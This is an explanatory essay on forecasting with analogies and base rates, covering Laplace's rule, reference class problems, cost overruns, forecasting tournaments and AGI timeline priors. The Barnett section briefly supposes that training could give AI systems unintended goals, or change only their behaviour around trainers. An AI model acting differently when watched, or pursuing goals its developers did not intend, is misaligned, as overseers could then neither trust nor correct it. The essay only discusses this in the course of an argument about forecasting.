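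Results about conflicts may not carry over to new technologies. An expert on pay disputes has probably seen dozens of them, and their outcomes often share a cause because the people involved tend to have similar goals and similar ways of pursuing them. New technologies rarely have such close precedents, so few experts could have the direct experience that accompanied the most accurate forecasts of conflicts. Those forecasters also chose from a short list of outcomes and didn't have to predict dates, whereas someone forecasting a technology usually has to work out the possible outcomes and often has to say when they will happen.

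### How people choose precedents

Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually look for analogies only until they find one that supports what they already expect. Their example is an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved at Eastport, Maine. Officials considered Milford Haven, a port in Wales, the most comparable site and looked no further. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

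Irrelevant details can also steer people toward a precedent. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

Gilovich then gave 42 political science students an imaginary international crisis and asked how the United States should respond. One version had details that recalled the Second World War, which many people associate with the failure to stand up to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and another had details that recalled Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in the first version and in small boats in the second. This difference has no bearing on whether to send troops, but students who read the Second World War version favored stronger intervention.

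Real decisions are harder to study because nobody can rerun them with different details. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded that most of the early American decisions to fight in Vietnam relied on forecasts from analogies. The Munich analogy implied that giving way would lead to a larger war. The Korean analogy implied that American troops could save South Vietnam, but that China might join the war if they went too far. The analogy with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, implied that the Americans would lose too.

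Khong thought that policymakers tend to choose analogies for their "superficial similarities" to the new situation, and *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies that phrase to the Obama administration's comparisons between Afghanistan and Vietnam. This criticism is easy to make once the outcome is known. American officials had some reason to doubt that Dien Bien Phu was a good precedent for their own war in Vietnam, because the United States was far stronger than France and was not trying to keep a colony, even though the precedent now looks obvious because it involved the same country and much the same enemy.

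People also disagree about which similarities are superficial. In both Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States fought insurgents on behalf of a corrupt and incompetent local government. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this similarity superficial. That seems wrong, or at least too quick, because such a government could easily be one of the reasons the United States lost, and forecasters should look for similarities that affect the outcome.

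The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a simple safeguard in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding what to do, officials should separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list how each precedent that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs.

One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a young American soldier died of a flu that seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. The likenesses to 1918 would include the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man. The differences would include antibiotics, which doctors did not have in 1918 to treat the pneumonia that often follows flu, and the lack of any sign that the virus was spreading outside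 the soldier's army base.

The lists do not show which items matter. They help mainly by making people look for differences, which someone who already likes a precedent is unlikely to do. Green and Armstrong's procedure includes the same step, then adds ratings and a rule for reaching a forecast.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether more than half of the country's rural pharmacies will be using delivery drones five years after regulators approve them. An expert lists five earlier products offered to the same pharmacies. The figures are invented.

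| Precedent | Similarity to drones (0–10) | Pharmacies using it after five years | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pill dispensers | 8 | 5% | No |
| Video consultations | 7 | 70% | Yes |
| Refrigerated vans | 6 | 60% | Yes |
| Barcode stock control | 4 | 80% | Yes |
| Home blood-test kits | 3 | 8% | No |

Green and Armstrong's rule is to use the precedent with the highest rating. Here that is the pill dispensers, so the forecast is no. If the expert had never heard of the dispensers, video consultations would have rated highest and the forecast would have been yes.

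Adding up the ratings on each side does not solve the problem. The three precedents for yes total 7 + 6 + 4 = 17, and the two for no total 8 + 3 = 11, so the forecast is now yes. But without video consultations the totals are 10 and 11, and the forecast goes back to no. The ministry could instead average the five percentages, weighted by similarity, which gives 44%. That figure describes the record poorly, because every product either reached at least 60% of pharmacies or stayed below 10%.

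When one precedent can change the answer, the expert needs to look at why that product succeeded or failed. The expert may have given the dispensers an 8 because drones are robots too. Suppose pharmacies rejected the dispensers because each one cost more than a small shop earns in a year, but will be able to pay for drones by the flight. The main cause of the failure would then not apply to drones, and the dispensers might deserve only a 3. With that score, both rules give yes, even if the expert drops any one of the five precedents. If pharmacies would have to buy the drones at a similar price, the 8 was about right and the ministry should not be confident either way.

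Ideally, the expert should settle the ratings and write down the reasons for them before working out the forecast. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adjusting the ratings until they produce the preferred answer.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Arguments about AI are full of analogies that nobody has rated or compared with others. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, has identified 55 ways of framing the technology, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon. In 2024 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that people who warn about the dangers of AI should largely stop using analogies as arguments. In his view, analogies give audiences the false impression that there is a specific and credible model of how future AI will behave.

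Barnett mainly complained that people pick analogies for the picture they evoke. His best example came from an interview in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated an art podcast's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered an equally valid comparison. He suspected that the dog would have undermined the point.

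Barnett had a similar objection to comparisons with evolution. Evolution favored humans who left more descendants, but it produced people who often want other things. Some writers expect training to produce AI systems with unintended goals in the same way. Barnett asked why they did not compare training with the way one person learns over a lifetime. He accepted that the chimpanzee and evolution analogies can show that an AI might turn out differently from what its developers intended, but he did not think they show that this is likely. He wanted detailed arguments about AI systems themselves.

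Some readers replied that direct arguments depend on analogies too. Barnett had predicted that people will deliberately shape AI systems to fill roles in human society, and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic answered that the word "straightforward" itself relies on a comparison with moving in a straight line, and that without an explicit model Barnett was still reasoning by analogy, in a more roundabout way. Stating an analogy openly at least lets other people see the argument.

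This is a fair criticism of Barnett's own forecast, which he had described as a picture and not an argument. But it doesn't justify the chimpanzee analogy, because even if all reasoning involves some comparison, people can check claims about how developers train AI systems, but mostly not whether an AI resembles an ape.

Another reader suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival, then explain why the first is better or where AI lies between the two. This reader thought the interview had partly done so, because the host then mentioned people who see AI as a tool, like a can opener or Google Maps. Barnett replied that this was a weak version of the opposing view, which few serious optimists about AI hold. Pairing analogies only helps if the rival is one that the other side would choose.

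People have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees, so a kind upbringing tends to produce a safe adult dog but a dangerous adult chimpanzee. Comparing Barnett's two animals raises a more useful question than either does alone, which is whether training changes an AI's underlying dispositions, as breeding does, or only its behavior around its trainers. Answering this requires studying AI systems, as Barnett wanted.

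Barnett accepted past cases as evidence if someone searches for all the relevant ones, including misleading ones, and calculates a base rate. His critic pointed out that people can always argue about which cases to include.

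## When do base rates predict well, and which past cases should count?

A ferry company has opened 20 routes, and three closed within a year. The base rate gives its next route a 15% chance of closing in its first year. The forecaster doesn't have to find the old route that most resembles the new one, but the new route has to belong with the other 20. Barnett's critic was right that people can always argue about whether it does.

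### Exchangeability

Anyone who uses the 15% assumes exchangeability, which means the new route could trade places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) formally defines outcomes as exchangeable if rearranging them never changes the probability of the whole sequence. For three routes, "closes, survives, survives" must be as likely as "survives, survives, closes".

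The routes can differ in length or traffic, as long as the forecaster has no reason to think the new one is unusual in a way that affects its chances. But if the three routes that closed were the company's latest, and all three opened after the price of fuel doubled, the order matters and 15% is probably too low. The figure is also wrong if the 20 old routes cross rivers and the new one crosses open sea.

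The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why this assumption lets people learn from the past. If a forecaster treats an endless series of outcomes as exchangeable, the forecaster must also reason as if each route had the same fixed but unknown chance of closing, independent of the others. The old routes are evidence about the new one because they help the forecaster estimate that chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalize David Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. The theorem doesn't show whether that assumption is true of the ferry company's routes.

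### From a count to a probability

Twenty routes is a small sample, so the true rate could be some way from 15%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to allow for this. Suppose that before seeing any routes, the forecaster considers every closure rate p from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After s closures in n routes, the forecaster weights each possible rate by how well it fits the record and takes the average:

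P(next route closes) = ∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the result is Laplace's rule of succession. For three closures in 20 routes, it gives 4/22, or about 18%. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary routes to the record, one that closed and one that survived. These two routes matter less as the record grows, so 30 closures in 200 routes would give 31/202, or 15.3%. By the same calculation, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 7% and 33%, so a record of 20 routes can establish little.

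Priors other than the uniform one give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more general formula, (s + k)/(n + kt), where t is the number of possible outcomes and k is any positive number. Laplace's rule has t = 2 and k = 1. If the company keeps k = 1 but distinguishes three outcomes (the route closes, runs a reduced service or runs in full), the chance of closure becomes 4/23, or 17%. A forecaster who wants to give the record less weight could keep two outcomes and set k = 5, which gives 8/30, or 27%.

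A good record also justifies more confidence that the next case will succeed than that a long run of cases all will. Suppose all 20 routes had survived. The rule would give the next route a 21/22 chance of surviving, or 95%. But a formula that Zabell derives from the same assumptions gives only a 21/41 chance, or 51%, that the next 20 would all survive.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and concluded that the odds on the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1. People have made fun of this ever since, because the rule is for forecasters who know little beyond the count, and anyone who knows some astronomy has much better grounds for expecting the sunrise.

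### Budgets for roads, railways and dams

Governments have used base rates most in budgeting for large construction projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) cites average cost overruns, after inflation, of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), nine out of ten transport projects cost more than planned. This record can help planners correct their next estimate because nearly all the errors are underestimates.

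Overruns vary widely around these averages, so Flyvbjerg uses the whole distribution. A planner finds similar completed projects, works out how often they overran and by how much, and decides how much risk to accept. In a class of 172 road projects, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. If the engineers estimate that a new road will cost $100 million, a budget of $132 million leaves about a one in five chance of going over. The British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004.

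*Should we build more large dams?* (2014) applies the method to 245 dams and also reports figures for railways. In each case below, the engineers' estimate is $100 million and the planner accepts a 20% risk of an overrun.

| Type of project | Increase needed | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 32% | $132 million |
| Railway | 57% | $157 million |
| Large dam | 99% | $199 million |

These figures are strong evidence that the original plans were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that the corrected budgets will be accurate. The correction works only if future planners make the same mistakes as past ones. A contractor who knows about an extra $32 million may also spend it.

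The records may be unrepresentative too. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), a study of overruns across many types of project, includes only projects with good written records, and it warns that the rest may have done worse. It also finds that the distributions have fat tails, so extreme overruns are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. One more extreme overrun can therefore greatly change the average of a small class.

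### The forecasting tournament

Roads are a favorable case for base rates because countries build many of them and the projects tend to go wrong in similar ways. World politics looks much less promising. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project won with thousands of volunteers whom the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had recruited online.

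*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the results. The organizers used the Brier score, which squares the difference between each possible answer's stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32. In the second year, the best individual scored 0.14, while giving every answer equal odds would have scored 0.53.

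The project's official forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. This lead was not due to base rates alone, because the project also identified its best forecasters, put them in teams and combined everyone's answers. In a more informative randomized trial within the project, some volunteers took about an hour of training, which covered reference classes (called "comparison classes"), averaging, statistical models and common biases. They were more accurate than untrained volunteers in all four years.

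To find out which parts of the training mattered, the project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. They tagged 69% of the explanations, and comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because forecasters weren't randomly assigned questions on which to use comparison classes, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. In an earlier study by Tetlock, which ran from 1987 to 2003, simple algorithms, including ones that just continued the recent trend in each case, beat all the groups of experts.

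Most of the tournament's questions concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. Kokotajlo reports that world politics seems somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty. The organizers also picked questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. So the results provide little evidence about forecasts of events that are very unlikely or decades away, which include many of the technological events people most want to forecast.

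### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked his readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so he would reach opposite conclusions about moving there depending on which rate he used. If English tuberculosis patients make up less than a tenth of each class, the two rates are consistent with Madeira helping all of them or harming all of them.

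Every case belongs to many classes, and the outcome can have a different frequency in each. This is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who introduced the term "reference class", recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If there are good figures for Englishmen and for patients but none for English patients, he thought we could only collect more data.

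Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects everyone, not only people who define probability as frequency, as some philosophers had thought. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the Englishman to take into account. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always relative to some description. There is a probability of benefiting given that someone is English and another given that someone has tuberculosis, but the man has no further probability of his own. That may be right, but he still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to go to Madeira.

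Reichenbach's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because narrow classes contain few past cases. Suppose the ferry company's new route goes to an island. The company could use any of these classes (the figures are invented).

| Class | Routes | Closed within a year | Forecast from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's island routes | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All the company's routes | 20 | 3 | 18% |
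| All ferry routes in the country | 600 | 60 | 10% |

The island routes most resemble the new one, but there are only four, so the true rate for such routes could easily be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The national record gives a precise rate for ferries in general, but most of those ferries don't go to islands.

The company can use both. It could start from the national rate b, treat it as worth w imaginary routes, and then add the island record:

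forecast = (s + w × b)/(n + w)

With b = 10% and w = 10, the forecast is (2 + 1)/(4 + 10), or 21%. Laplace's rule is the special case where b is one half and w is 2. To choose w, the company could look at how much the rates for other small groups of routes, such as night ferries or summer-only services, have differed from the national rate. If the differences have nearly always been small, w should be larger. With w = 40, the forecast falls to 14%.

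A forecaster with plenty of data can also test the reference classes. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares how well different ways of grouping similar companies would have predicted past sales growth. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses a stricter approach, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average within each of many overlapping classes. For example, about 20% of the routes given a 20% chance of closing should close, and the same should hold among island routes, night ferries and other classes. This takes a great many cases, and it still makes forecasts right only on average.

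Engineers can't estimate the cost of a fusion power plant from past fusion plants, because nobody has built a fleet of them. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) reports that leading institutions now take their reference classes from other very large projects, and calls this the only practical way to correct early estimates using real data. It also acknowledges doubts about whether the risks of those projects apply to fusion. If fusion plants overran their budgets as roads do, adding 32% to the budget would reduce the risk of an overrun to one in five, but if they overran as dams do, the budget would have to double to reach the same risk. Engineers therefore need to ask what makes dams overrun, and whether the same causes will affect fusion plants.

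### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a LessWrong user named taw applied base rates to the singularity, the idea that machines will become smarter than people, improve themselves and transform the world. The post, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, puts it in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or bad, and says that such beliefs have come true 0% of the time. It argues similarly against cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, on the grounds that nothing that promised eternal life has ever worked. taw challenged readers to find a class in which either idea did well.

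One reader suggested comparing cryonics with technologies for reviving people from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as CPR and heart transplants. But the reader noted that these examples all involved the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain. Another commenter put taw's own skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero as well.

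Hanson had already chosen a different class, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, so he expected another jump to much faster growth. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever the outcome, one of the players could say afterwards that it fit their class. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, two cases in which anyone who predicted more of the same would have looked foolish.

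Yudkowsky also accused Hanson and taw of using base rates to shut down argument by dismissing any reason to think the new case was different as a typical excuse. Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's detailed arguments and was only warning that such arguments tend to be weak. He suggested that both sides discuss how reliable their concepts had been in the past. Hanson seems right that it is fair to say in advance what kind of evidence one distrusts. But Yudkowsky's complaint applies to taw, whose post allows almost no evidence to count against a base rate of zero.

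Yudkowsky doubted that people often succeed in predicting 20 years ahead by picking a convenient class of past cases and ignoring the details. A reader pointed out that people feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, but a forecaster who looked only at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing by 2% or 3% a year. Yudkowsky agreed that these were good examples but said they might be cherry-picked, and asked how the same method would have done on nuclear weapons or the moon landing.

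Yudkowsky also proposed trusting a base rate when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, and when similar forces affect all of them. He thought that forecasts of when students will finish their essays pass this test, and compared them to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

The rule works well for the ferries. Routes across rivers vary in length and traffic, and that range would include another river route but not one across open sea. As with analogies, only differences that could affect the outcome should count, so it wouldn't matter if a new ferry were blue and the other 20 were all white.

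Classes that mix very different cases are a bigger difficulty. Beliefs in a coming new world include biblical prophecies and plans for political revolution, which have very little in common. The singularity may differ from each of these no more than they differ from each other. If so, the class counts under the rule, even though Yudkowsky wanted to exclude it. To exclude it, he has to argue that forecasts about machines succeed or fail for different reasons than prophecies do. This is plausible, but it is an argument about causes, and comparing differences adds little to it.

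taw's zero has problems of its own. Someone who predicted in 1800 that machines would transform ordinary life would have been right, so the rate is zero only if that kind of new world is too gradual to count. The people who draw up the class decide this, and in taw's case nobody had compiled a list of predictions and checked them.

Still, having to choose a comparison class doesn't make base rates useless in general. The tournament forecasters had to choose too, and their use of comparison classes was associated with better forecasts. To estimate whether a government will fall within six months, a forecaster could count earlier governments in that country, coalition governments everywhere, or governments that faced a similar scandal. But those forecasters found out within months whether they were right, so they could learn which classes worked. The sensible classes for a falling government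 also probably give fairly similar answers, perhaps 5% and 15%, whereas one class for the singularity gave zero and another suggested that something enormous was coming.

### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

In a 2019 summary of the tournament, Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term. By then, people were using it for trends, other people's opinions, averages of several methods, gut feelings about what is likely, and a general suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

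The worry is that people trust these other habits because of evidence that doesn't support them. The tournament is some evidence for counting similar cases, but it doesn't show that weird ideas are usually false. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, because the term "reference class" at least makes it natural to ask which class and why. In one conversation, someone had argued that any forecast of AI rapidly advancing past human abilities has to use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backward, since base rates work best when there are many past cases to count.

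A later reviewer thought the proposal went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful. In the reviewer's experience, telling people to drop the term tended to make conversations worse, so the reviewer suggested just asking them what they meant. Kokotajlo called this more moderate proposal sensible but stood by the original. Another reader still used both terms as rough labels for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

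Their disagreement is partly about how people behave in conversation, and both sides had only anecdotes. For a written forecast, the reviewer's version seems sufficient. If a writer states the class, the number of cases and the outcome of each, readers can check the claim whether or not the writer uses the term "outside view".

### Combining several classes

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is always more than one. His post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything specific that the forecaster knows. For example, when choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, most people combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their usual taste in food without thinking about it. But someone who has just eaten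 a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour should adjust their forecast of how much they will enjoy the meal.

For the ferry, the company might give the national record 50% of the weight, its own 20 routes 30% and the island routes 20%. The forecast is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 18% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 20%. This is close to the 21% from the earlier formula, but the agreement is partly luck, because both calculations use weights that somebody made up. The three classes are also not independent evidence, because the two island closures appear in all three rows of the table.

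The adjustment is risky because it brings back the inside view that misled the curriculum committee. Muehlhauser thought it could work when people understand the causes well. His example was the speed at which computer chips carry out steps one after another, which had risen for decades and stalled in 2004, as engineers who studied heat and power use had expected. A reader asked whether this was hindsight, and a researcher who later went through the industry's published roadmaps reported in the comments that they contained warnings of a possible barrier around that time. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would definitely stall, and the roadmaps' targets for chip speed stayed far too high until 2007. The engineers understood enough to doubt the trend, but apparently not enough to replace it with a confident forecast.

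Combining reference classes helps most when their estimates differ moderately and past forecasts show which classes deserve more weight. It helps much less with the singularity, because the estimates can differ so much that the forecast depends almost entirely on the weights, and no one has a record of similar forecasts from which to set them. If one class gives a probability of zero and another gives 90%, equal weights produce a forecast of 45%, while giving the first class nine-tenths of the weight produces 9%.

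## When do base rates fail?

Nobody has a list of past singularities to count, but a base rate can fail even when the record is long and people agree on what belongs in it. This happened recently in mathematics. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists conjectures from Wikipedia with the dates they were proposed and, where applicable, settled. The group last updated the list in 2020 and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that an open conjecture had an even chance of staying open for another century, regardless of its age.

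At that rate, the chance that someone settles a given problem within six months is 1 − 0.5^(0.5/100), or about 0.35%. For 100 problems, the expected number settled is about 0.35, so the most likely number is zero.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and no earlier year had more than four.

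The old rate, a half-life of 100 years, fit the past well. It implies about 21 solutions over those 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's count. Even a forecaster who expected every year to match the record high would have predicted only two solutions in six months.

### The process changes

A base rate summarizes the process that produced the past cases, so it can mislead when that process changes. For conjectures, the process was human mathematicians having ideas, but in 2026 AI systems began doing the same work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a single release in October, for which OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, and each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The problems were as hard as ever, but AI systems were now working on them,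 so a problem open in 2026 was no longer exchangeable with one open in 1990.

Economists call such a change a structural break. The econometrician David Hendry, who has studied failed economic forecasts since the 1990s, often with Michael Clements, argues that the most damaging breaks are shifts in the average level of whatever people are forecasting. Suppose a bakery sells about 100 loaves a day for ten years, then its only rival closes and sales jump to 150. A forecaster who uses the ten-year average will still predict about 100 loaves months later and will be too low every day. A forecaster who repeats yesterday's figure will make a large error only on the day sales jump.

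Hendry and Clements showed that after a break, crude methods of this kind can forecast better than a model that fits the past much more closely. They do worse in stable periods, because yesterday's sales also reflect the weather and other chance events. A forecaster therefore has to judge how likely a break is before deciding how much of the record to use.

Governments can break a historical pattern by relying on it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend on people's expectations, which change when policy changes. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But firms hire more when prices rise faster than wages, and once workers expect inflation, they ask for raises to match it.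 In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. The earlier data were accurate, but they came from a period when nobody was trying to exploit the pattern.

### Nothing like it has happened

Some events have no past cases at all, so the only record is a run of years in which they did not happen. Laplace's rule can turn that run into a probability. After n such years, it gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next year will also pass without the event, then (n + 2)/(n + 3) for the year after, and so on. When we multiply these together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance that the event happens at least once in the next t years is:

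P = t/(n + t + 1)

People have applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a human. AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years of failure. The chance of success within ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could argue that serious attempts began only 14 years ago, in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That gives 10/25, or 40%. The forecast more than triples because the shorter record contains fewer years of failure, even though today's technology is the same in both cases.

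The forecast can also depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that does not depend on the unit. It puts the chance of at least one event at t/(n + t), where n is the time observed without an event and t is the time ahead. This gives the region a 50% chance of another quiet decade. The formula changes the AGI estimates only slightly, from 12% to 12.5% and from 40% to 42%.

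A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives any event a 50% chance of happening in the first year of observation. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, and in 2003 the same chance of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, collapsing within a year of opening. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The years without AGI since then have reduced this initial optimism but not removed it.

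Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces the 50% with a lower figure based on what people could have known at the start. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/F, the formula becomes:

P = t/(F + n + t − 1)

Setting F to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table applies the formula to AGI within the next ten years.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
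|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting date matters much less in the lower rows, where the forecast depends mostly on F. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so the number of decades they count makes little difference.

Davidson estimated F from four reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggested a first-year chance between 1/300 and 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130, and a limit on how many such breakthroughs we should expect in a decade suggested less than 1/100. AI Impacts' list of conjectures suggested about 1/170. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as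 the central estimate. The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least relevant class, and AI has since made their historical rate out of date.

If people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. Davidson argued that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3%.

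He also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. Because both were growing quickly, many more trials would take place by 2036, which raised the central estimate to 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. He combined the methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

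One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of the method, called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. That seems too harsh, because the first-trial probability expresses how hard the project looked at the outset, and people can have reasonable opinions about that. But the reader is right that no historical record supports that probability, and the forecast depends on it more than on anything else.

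Another common objection is that the chance of success should rise as technology improves, but the formula assumes it is constant. Davidson tested a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in the question keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will live near the end of the wait, so someone asking now is probably near the end too. But interest in a technology can grow for decades without the technology arriving, so this is weak evidence at best.

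The method's most important limitation, which Davidson listed himself, is that it leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from general. Now it makes them too low. With F at 300 and a trial defined as a year, the calculated chance of AGI in the next year was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 today. It fell because the method counts the six years in between as six more failures, even though AI went from struggling with arithmetic to proving famous theorems in that time. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, and that evidence should now count for far more than the starting point.

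### The cases are few, or they move together

Davidson's class of technologies that transformed society assumed only two past examples, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by half. A long list can have the same weakness if its cases are not independent. In the early 2000s, American banks bundled thousands of home loans from different states, and investors relied on the low rate at which such loans had failed in the past. But the borrowers all depended on house prices, so when prices fell across the country, loans failed everywhere at once. The thousands of loans had provided evidence about only a few housing markets.

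Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If any two cases in a list of n have a correlation of r, the list is worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is 100/20.8, or slightly fewer than five.

Dependence between events also makes extreme results less surprising. If mathematical problems were solved independently at the record rate of two every six months, the chance of 32 or more being solved in that time would be less than one in 10²⁶. But a single new technique can solve several problems. If problems were always solved in batches of eight, at the same average rate, 32 solutions would be only four separate events, and the chance would be about one in 7,500. That would still be strong evidence that something had changed, but a forecaster who ignored the batches would greatly overstate it.

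### Only the survivors are left to count

Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological efforts that had succeeded and found that they took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out efforts that failed, so reading the median as an even chance of success within 75 years would overstate a new effort's chances. If 11 similar efforts never succeeded, only about a quarter of all 22 succeeded within 75 years. Davidson tried to allow for this bias in his more conservative estimate, a 25% chance of success within a century.

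The AI Impacts list of conjectures has the same kind of problem. Its half-life applies to conjectures that people remember as notable, and a conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes famous. The list therefore probably leaves out many quick solutions and makes mathematics look slower than it was. This matters less for a forecaster interested only in famous problems, because the new case was selected in the same way as the old ones.

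The choice of when to start counting can also inflate a base rate. Sevilla and Erdil found three pandemics on Wikipedia's list that killed more than 3% of the world's population, the first being the Antonine Plague in the second century. If we start counting in the year of that plague because it is the first one we know about, the record is certain to contain at least one pandemic. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend leaving the first one out of the count.

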